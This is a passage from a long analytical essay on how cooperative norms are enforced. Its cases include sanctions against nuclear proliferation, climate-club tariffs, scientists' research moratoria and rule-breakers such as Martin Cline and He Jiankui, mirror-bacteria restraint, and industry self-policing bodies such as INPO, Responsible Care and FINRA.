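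Suppose ten states would each gain 20 from having a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on the United States and would lose 50 if it imposed sanctions, while two are isolated and would lose only 5. If all ten believe the threat, the eight never begin and the two go ahead. A researcher who looks only at the sanctions the United States imposed will count two cases and two failures, although the threat deterred eight of the ten states.

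Miller tested this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that imposed sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme. But after the threats became credible, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start one. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*. Threats can also stop a programme already under way if a dependent country has underestimated the risk of sanctions. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, cites Taiwan as an example.

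The selection problem also makes the theory hard to prove, because a state that was deterred looks much like one that never wanted a bomb. A claim that sanctions work best where nobody sees them could excuse almost any failure, as Guala complained about punishment in small societies. Miller's argument is stronger because he predicts which states will hold back, and he could check the prediction against their dependence on the United States. But friendly states may also have held back because they felt safer under American protection. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF debate objected that Miller neglected the Soviet Union's part in preventing proliferation and the controls that suppliers placed on nuclear technology from the mid-1970s. Those controls began at about the same time as the American threats, so their effects are difficult to separate.

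### North Korea and Iran

North Korea had little to lose from American sanctions. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That bargain broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

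The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test. The sanctions have made North Korea poorer, but it has kept its weapons, partly because China, which accounts for most of its trade, has not wanted the country to collapse. Inspectors had caught the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, but other states lacked a punishment that was both severe enough to work and safe enough to use, since a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery.

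Iran stayed in the treaty, and its opponents eventually used force. Its secret enrichment plant at Natanz came to light in 2002. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the atomic agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.

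The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made verification harder. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. On 28 February 2026, only eight months after the first attacks, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, which suggests that those attacks had not settled the matter.

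Other governments may conclude from the two cases that a bomb protects them from attack, because North Korea left the treaty, built one and was not attacked, while Iran had none and was attacked twice. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, had already warned that threats work only if a government believes it can avoid punishment by complying. It argued that Washington's conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya had weakened that belief. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its ruler.

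### Tariffs against climate free riders

Climate treaties face the same problem as the 20 countries in the invented example, with much more money at stake. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries but did little to punish those that exceeded their limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. Barrett pointed out that such a country could cancel the penalty by demanding a higher limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or could fail to comply again. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its target, and it announced its withdrawal in 2011.

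In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a tonne, and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however the goods were made. In his simulations, countries did very little to cut emissions without the tariff, but a tariff of a few per cent was enough to make most of them join when the carbon price was modest. A club was much harder to hold together at $100 a tonne, because the cost of membership rises with the carbon price while the tariff on outsiders stays the same.

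Trade penalties can influence a powerful state. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the World Trade Organization let the European Union retaliate. The EU chose targets such as citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election, and President Bush dropped the tariffs before the retaliation began. But the EU was an injured party responding to a breach of rules that both sides had accepted. A climate club would also punish countries that had never joined, which raises Nozick's question of when a group may charge people for a benefit they did not request.

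Seven years before Nordhaus's proposal, Barrett raised other objections to trade penalties in climate treaties. A tariff must hurt outsiders to be effective, but the more it hurts, the less they may believe that members will impose it, since the members' own consumers and exporters would suffer too. Countries that consider the climate agreement unfair may retaliate and start a trade war. The tariff must also apply to members who break their promises, or countries will join just to avoid it. But members who fear the penalty may then weaken the promises.

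Nordhaus accepted that his tariff would need changes to international trade law. Poor countries can also object that the club would make them pay for a problem that rich countries did more to cause. Members could respond by sharing the tariff revenue or setting up something like the Multilateral Fund, though cutting carbon emissions costs far more than replacing CFCs.

Governments have so far preferred milder measures. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, based on the emissions from making them. The charge protects European producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, but a country remains free to pollute when making other goods. The G7 countries launched a Climate Club in December 2022 without a tariff on outsiders.

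## Scientists' moratoria and the researchers who broke them

Scientists have sometimes stopped a line of research by asking one another to. Such a pause, called a moratorium, usually has no tariffs or inspectors to enforce it, but colleagues and institutions can still withhold most of what a researcher works for. Funding bodies decide who gets money, journals decide which papers to publish, universities control posts and laboratories, and other scientists decide whom to invite, cite and admire. This form of exclusion is inexpensive, since a funder can give the money to somebody else.

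These sanctions have little effect on people who can find money elsewhere. For most of the period between 1980 and 1997, the US government refused to pay for research on in vitro fertilisation. Cook-Deegan explains in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, that the work moved to private centres funded by patients' fees and donations. By refusing to fund the research, the government lost its most direct means of controlling or even monitoring it.

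### The pause on gene splicing

The best-known moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. In 1970 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to splice together DNA from a monkey virus and a bacterial virus and put it into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, fearing that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found easier ways to splice genes, and in July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers better.

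In February 1975 about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume the work safely. On the day the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for work it funded. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, specified the kind of laboratory and carrier DNA each experiment needed, and the NIH could stop the grants of researchers who broke the rules.

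Cook-Deegan knew of no breach of the voluntary pause. The pause was short, and the scientists who kept it thought the research might be dangerous, including to themselves. Once the guidelines were in force, researchers had another reason to comply. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, and a scandal in one laboratory could have brought stricter laws for all of them. That threat worked a little like collective liability, and even privately funded researchers followed the guidelines.

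### Breaches at San Francisco and Harvard

The guidelines soon hindered several laboratories that were racing to be the first to clone the insulin gene. The laboratories worked around the clock, but the NIH committee met four times a year. In January 1977 the committee provisionally approved a new piece of carrier DNA called pBR322, but researchers were not allowed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, heard by telephone of the approval and used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene.

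Members of the laboratory learned on 4 February that the director had not certified pBR322, but they continued the experiments into March. The head of the department then told an NIH official about this informally. He later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, repeated the work with carrier DNA that the NIH had certified, and shared the credit when the university announced its success in May. The public first heard about the breach in September, from a journalist at *Science*. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

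They did not pursue the matter further, although the university's own safety committee had told the NIH that there was no satisfactory explanation for the experiments after 4 February. In 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent dispute found that the breach might have begun as an honest mistake, but that the researchers had knowingly gone on using the results. He also found that their published data came from the forbidden experiment, and he refused to enforce the university's patent. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997, holding that the breach had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent. The breach does not seem to have endangered anyone, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the alternatives.

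Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School fared worse without breaking the guidelines. He had helped write them but said openly that the dangers were imaginary. An environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, and he lost his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months while Harvard and the NIH investigated. They found muddled paperwork but no unsafe experiments. Thomas had misled Harvard's safety committee to hurry it along, but everyone in his laboratory said he kept to the rules. The sanction fell on the wrong laboratory because outsiders could check for a missing form much more easily than they could find out what was in a test tube.

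### Martin Cline's two patients

Martin Cline, who headed the division of blood diseases and cancer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting a working gene into patients' cells. He asked the university's ethics committee for permission in May 1979. To avoid the recombinant DNA guidelines, he offered to cut the DNA into fragments first. Four outside experts all thought the experiment was premature, and after more than a year the committee had still not decided.

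Cline went abroad instead. On 10 July 1980, he treated a 21-year-old woman at a hospital in Israel for thalassaemia, a disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He took some of her blood cells, mixed them with DNA carrying the gene, irradiated part of her bone marrow to make room, and returned 700 million treated cells to her. He repeated the procedure the next day, and on 15 and 16 July he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples in a similar way. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal on 17 July.

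He had also told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but then used it because he thought it was more likely to work. Nobody had tested that form of the procedure in animals. Both patients lived for more than a decade, helped by other treatments.

Rumours spread among blood specialists over the summer and reached a scientist at the NIH, who told the ethicist at its hospital. The ethicist tracked Cline down by telephone at a Montreal hotel, and Cline denied everything. In September the NIH wrote to UCLA, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* ran the story on its front page.

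Cline resigned as head of his division, and the NIH ended several of his grants early. The best record of the penalties is DAB (1982), a decision by the appeals board of the US health department. It concerns $162,283 that the NIH withheld from a grant for gene transfer in mice. Cline had applied for that grant on 27 June 1980, writing that any treatment of patients would have to await the results, but two weeks later he was treating the woman in Israel.

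The NIH also required advance approval for Cline's future work on patients or with recombinant DNA. It sent its report on the case to the people who would judge his later applications, an official form of shared reputation. Cline appealed, arguing that the penalties were too harsh, that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked expertise, and that recombinant DNA was no riskier than the alternative. The board upheld the penalties, reasoning that a scientist's later assurance that nobody was harmed does not remove the danger of letting people act without review.

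The NIH could punish Cline because he depended on it for much of his research money and had broken written rules. Those rules applied abroad because UCLA had promised the government that its staff would obey them wherever they worked. UCLA also had good reason to investigate him, since its own funding was at risk. Losing NIH money would have mattered much less to a private doctor funded by rich patients.

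### He Jiankui's sixty confidants

In 2012 scientists showed that CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, could edit genes, and altering human embryos soon became practical. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to try to create such a child until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But the norm was not entirely clear. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. In China, guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting an edited embryo, but they had no legal force, as Chen, Ma and colleagues explain in *Making sense of it all* (2021).

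He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. He wanted to edit their embryos to disable a gene that the virus uses to infect cells, although sperm washing already prevented fathers from infecting their children. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child followed. His own data suggested that the edits had not produced the mutation he wanted.

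Many people could have raised the alarm. Cohen reports in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* that the scientist's publicist listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Some knew only of the scientist's ambition, while others knew that a woman was pregnant. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that the experiment was risking a child's health and asked not to be kept informed. Matthew Porteus of Stanford argued against it for most of an hour and assumed he had succeeded. A Chinese geneticist who sat in the room while couples discussed their consent forms told Cohen that it was none of his business.

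Their silence had several causes. Scientists usually keep what colleagues tell them confidential, because they could not discuss unfinished work if rivals might steal it. Greely (2019) adds in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that an informer may lose collaborators and even be sued. Porteus considered telling someone but did not know where to go, and no international body existed to receive such a report. This is an unusually pure case of second-order free riding, since an informer would have borne all the burden and gained almost nothing. Chen and colleagues think the confidants share some of the blame, because the experiment stopped once the public heard about it. If one of them had spoken out in spring 2018, the third child would probably never have been conceived.

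The project became public on 26 November 2018, after a journalist found a description of it that the scientist had posted in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. Two days later, the scientist defended his work at a summit in Hong Kong. There, the summit's chair, David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The central problem, he told Cohen in *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*, was that "we had no authority to stop him".

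The university dismissed the scientist in January 2019. In December a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Chinese investigators said he had forged the ethics approval, but they published no evidence.

### Why the threat of disgrace did not deter him

Most cheats hope nobody will notice, but a scientist who wants credit for being first has to announce what he did, so deterrence depends on how he expects his colleagues to react. Greely describes the experiment as a gamble on a glittering future. Suppose a researcher's present career is worth 100 to him, and a forbidden experiment will make it worth 250 if people admire the result and 20 if they shun him. He gains on average by going ahead if he thinks the chance of admiration is above 80/230, or about 35%. If a shunned researcher can still find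 work elsewhere, so that his career is worth 60, the threshold falls to about 21%.

He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration. He told the summit's organisers that he had met all the published criteria, and one organiser thought he saw himself as another Robert Edwards, who pioneered in vitro fertilisation and won a Nobel Prize. The *People's Daily* website at first celebrated the twins' birth as a historic breakthrough. His confidants may also have misled him. Some objected strongly, but one who had advised him against the experiment called the pregnancy "quite an achievement" when told of it.

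| | Martin Cline | He Jiankui |
|---|---|---|
| How it came out | Rumours, an NIH enquiry and a newspaper | A registry entry that a journalist found |
| From the first attempt to exposure | About 3 months | At least 10 months |
| From exposure to the main penalty | About 15 months | About 13 months |
| Who punished | His university and his main funder | His university and a criminal court |
| Main penalty | Loss of his post and several grants | Loss of his post, prison and a fine |

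The two cases differ most in detection. Rumours about Cline reached the NIH, which had rules and an office to enforce them. He Jiankui's confidants worked in several countries and had no such office in common. Even the NIH acted too late for Cline's patients, and both men had already done what the rules were meant to prevent.

Greely wanted scientists to ruin He Jiankui's career for a long time, with journals refusing his papers and funders refusing him money, but also warned that official blacklists could turn into persecution. The exclusion has been incomplete. After leaving prison in April 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing. In February 2023, Hong Kong gave him a visa under a scheme to attract talent, then cancelled it within days. He has since promoted editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. The law now probably restrains him more than his colleagues do, because China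 made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo.

The Chinese state also punished the researchers in a more recent case, in which they treated a child rather than edited an embryo. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the girl's condition was not life-threatening. The researchers did not mention her 2025 death in their paper. According to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026), the authorities dismissed two researchers and disciplined several others in November 2026. Qiu (2026), in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, argues that regulation alone will not fix the conditions behind such cases.

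### Restraint or lack of interest?

Scandals reveal who broke a norm but not how many people kept it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of its case studies.

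One concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for COVID-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines on the usual evidence. Ethics committees are wary of these trials but do not forbid them, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. Korzekwa notes that the people who decide on safety have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

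Another case is geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates that it could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits for $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. The taboo on discussing it depended on a few prominent people. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published an article on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already built careers.

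Nuclear power, the third case, had paying customers, but most of the restraint came from governments, through bans and safety rules that made plants more expensive. In the other two cases, it is unclear whether anybody was tempted. If a technology would benefit the world by $1 billion a year but its developer could collect only $5 million of that and would have to spend $10 million, no company would build it even if nobody objected. A cooler climate is hard to charge for because it benefits everyone, and a vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. Korzekwa regards this as the main reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to temptation.

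The norm did not stop a company that found a way to charge for geoengineering. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and sold "cooling credits" to customers. The following January, the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. The balloons carried too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but the episode suggests that the earlier restraint was partly due to the lack of a business model.

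Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that abandoned technologies, which end up as footnotes, could never have worked. It lists many candidates, including dozens of cancelled nuclear weapons programmes and mechanical sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. But it concedes that some projects ended because they were expensive or seemed unworkable. Miller had the same difficulty with countries that never tried to build a bomb.

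Embryo editing is better evidence of restraint than any of these. By 2018 many laboratories had the equipment, and fertility clinics had customers who might have paid. As far as anyone knows, only one team implanted edited embryos. The norm therefore probably restrained many people, even though it didn't stop He Jiankui.

It is now under more pressure. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on researchers who edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and on colleagues who fear what may follow. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair defective genes and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. A company with private investors does not need NIH grants, and academic scientists'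 respect may matter less to it than the approval of regulators and parents.

### Bacteria that nobody can make yet

The newest effort at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life mostly uses only one. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and biologists might one day assemble a whole bacterium from them. Immune systems, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and crops.

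In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* asking researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her project. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue. The biologist John Glass, quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), believes almost everyone now agrees.

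Conditions are more favourable than they were for embryo editing. The warning came early, probably a decade or more before anyone could succeed. The research is long and expensive, so funders have a chance to notice it and refuse to pay for it. Scientists also have less reason to expect praise for making an organism that their colleagues consider a threat to life on Earth. But the norm has not really been tested, because nobody can break it yet.

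Agreement is also harder to reach on the steps that lead to a mirror bacterium. Cara (2026) writes in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research. However, mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make these drugs much easier to produce but also bring a living mirror bacterium closer. A researcher could build the ribosome for medical reasons without breaking a norm that forbids only the finished organism. Scientists who agree about the bacterium still disagree about whether to stop at the ribosome.

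## Industries that police their own members

Unlike scientists who agree to a moratorium, the craft guilds that organised many of Europe's urban trades from the Middle Ages until about 1800 had their own inspectors and could fine or expel members. A weaver or goldsmith generally had to belong to the local guild to work in a town, so expulsion could end his livelihood there.

### Guild inspectors

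*The Trouble with Guilds*, an online essay, lists quality and training among the main arguments of the guilds' defenders. It explains that inspection could help buyers who could not judge goods for themselves. One weaver's bad cloth could also damage the reputation of every weaver in the town. The historian S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that a master lost money on a new apprentice and recovered it only once the apprentice became useful. A rival who then lured the apprentice away was free riding on the master's teaching. A guild could discourage this by refusing work to runaway apprentices.

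Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, accepts that guilds sometimes helped the economy, but argues that they mainly enriched their members. Rulers granted and enforced a guild's exclusive right to a trade, its members used that right to charge more, and the guild gave the rulers part of the profit. According to AIER, an American free-market institute, guild inspection was unreliable enough that many customers looked for other ways to check quality, and some towns set up their own inspections.

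An inspector who confiscates thin cloth may be protecting buyers or shutting out a competitor who sells to the poor, so inspections alone can't settle the dispute. The admission rules are better evidence. Many guilds refused women and Jews however skilled they were, and made entry easier for masters' sons, which makes little sense if the purpose was to keep out bad workers. *Guilds and the Economy* adds that after about 1500 guilds slowly weakened in England and the Netherlands but grew stronger in much of Spain, Portugal, Scandinavia and the German lands. The English and Dutch economies were among the most successful of the period. That fits Ogilvie's view, although growing trade may have weakened the guilds, rather than weaker guilds allowing trade to grow.

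### Twenty-six utilities in one room

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Each company had good reason to care about the others' plants, because one more accident might turn the public and the government against every reactor. The companies also insured one another against damage to their plants, a form of collective liability. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, takes its title from this predicament.

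Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and reduces the chance of a serious accident at its plant by one percentage point. An accident would cost that company $600 million and each of 25 others $200 million. The company would gain only $6 million on average from the precaution, so it does not take it. The others would gain an average of $2 million each, or $50 million together, so as a group they have reason to make the company take it. But none of them would spend $10 million alone to gain $2 million. INPO avoids this second-order free riding by charging every company according to the number of reactors it owns.

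The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011, while looking for a model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and analysis, then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

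Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The companies' joint insurer could also see the grades and charged the better plants less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none had ever left.

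INPO kept the grades from the public, which probably made inspectors and plant staff more candid but made its work harder for outsiders to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that inspectors were sometimes not sceptical enough and asked whether an industry-funded body could be impartial. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had missed the danger.

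Even so, the industry's record improved greatly. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president reported in 2010 that a typical reactor produced 91% of its maximum output, up from 63% in the 1980s. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures don't show how much INPO contributed, because every plant joined, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

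### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The main record is a confidential letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), Philadelphia Electric's president, sent the NRC a copy and said it raised "no new substantive issues".

INPO's inspectors told the company's top executives in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse. A year later they gave it the lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives became defensive, and the plant kept running until the NRC closed it on 31 March 1987. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and a witness said that everyone in the room was once asleep at the same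 time.

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate gave a different account. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. When the engineers complained to the company's managers and nothing changed, they went to the NRC. INPO had correctly recognized that the plant was badly managed, but for more than two years it could not make the company fix the problem.

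INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company had removed the plant manager, shift supervisors and operators, but Pate told the board in a letter that nobody at headquarters seemed to have answered for the failure. He called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter. The chairman, Lee Everett, retired in April, "as a direct result" of INPO's criticism, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

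The board might have removed them anyway, since the NRC had also rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. According to the campaign group, the shutdown lasted two years and cost at least $250 million. INPO could not have imposed such a shutdown by itself. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", whose presence gave companies a reason to listen to their peers.

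### The chemical industry's codes

Chemical companies faced a similar problem after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They called for companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

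King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions that the plants had reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity:

E = Σ *e*/*q*

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that a plant released, and *q* is the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that the law required a company to report. That threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

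Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

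King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made dirty companies look more like clean ones and so reduced the pressure on them to improve. Their evidence for this motive is indirect, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox measured only emissions, and there is some evidence that members had fewer accidents than comparable companies in those years, perhaps because an explosion hurts a plant's owner more directly than routine pollution does.

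From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect, but the article he cited came out in 2005, too early to assess the new audits. Two later studies covered 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

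Certification may have had a small effect that these results didn't detect. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, not whether its emissions were below a limit, so a company could pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

### Brokers who have to join

A chemical company can leave its trade association and keep making chemicals, but an American brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, a private non-profit body created in 2007 from two older self-regulators, writes rules, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar individual brokers from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm or broker that loses the appeal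 can then go to court.

In 2004 the SEC introduced a voluntary scheme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the scheme four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market, and the SEC's chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed".

Compulsory membership has not made FINRA reliable at detecting fraud. Bernard Madoff, who had been vice chairman of one of its predecessors, ran an enormous investment fraud until he confessed in December 2008, even though examiners had regularly visited his brokerage. FINRA pointed out that the fraud was in his advisory business, largely outside its authority, but its own 2009 review found that examiners had come across suspicious facts and not pursued them. The review also found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had warned about another large fraud, run by Allen Stanford.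 Oversight by a public agency does not guarantee that fraud will be stopped either, since the SEC had also received detailed warnings about Madoff and failed to stop him.

FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which gives the industry a shared reputation system much like the one Greif attributed to the Maghribi traders. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year, even though employers could see their records. They often moved to firms that already employed other advisers with records, so news of misconduct did not lead to a boycott.

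Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too lenient or too powerful. Some think a body that depends on its members' fees will go easy on them, while small firms complain that FINRA treats them more harshly than the big banks. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not use so much power unless the government reviewed its decision first.

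### Discipline or shelter

| Scheme | Can a firm leave and stay in business? | Who stands behind the scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| Craft guilds | Rarely in the same town | Rulers who shared the profits |
| INPO | Hardly, because it could lose its insurance | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Responsible Care | Yes | No agency that enforces the codes |
| FINRA | Not if it deals with the public | The SEC, which reviews rules and penalties |

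Responsible Care was weak because companies could leave if they disliked its demands, or stay and ignore them. Guilds had the compulsory membership and government support that it lacked, but Ogilvie's evidence suggests they used both against outsiders. Whether a scheme serves the public depends on whether the authority behind it shares the public's interests. The NRC gained nothing from high electricity prices, whereas a ruler who took a share of a guild's profits had little reason to ask whether its rules helped customers.

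A power to expel members is also more dangerous among direct competitors, who can gain from one another's punishment. A master who got a rival expelled could take his customers. Nuclear companies in the 1980s, by contrast, mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a shutdown in Philadelphia brought little business to a company in Georgia. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association can use.

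A body that defends an industry in public is also badly placed to expose the industry's failures. The chemical association began as a way to protect its members from regulation. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, and its president told the oil spill commission that INPO could not advocate for nuclear power.

The commission thought oil companies could adopt much of INPO's approach but expected more difficulty, because they were more numerous and varied than nuclear companies and were reluctant to let competitors' engineers see their technology. It concluded that self-policing could supplement public regulation but not replace it. Wheeler takes the same view of AI in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

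## When a single violation can cause the whole harm

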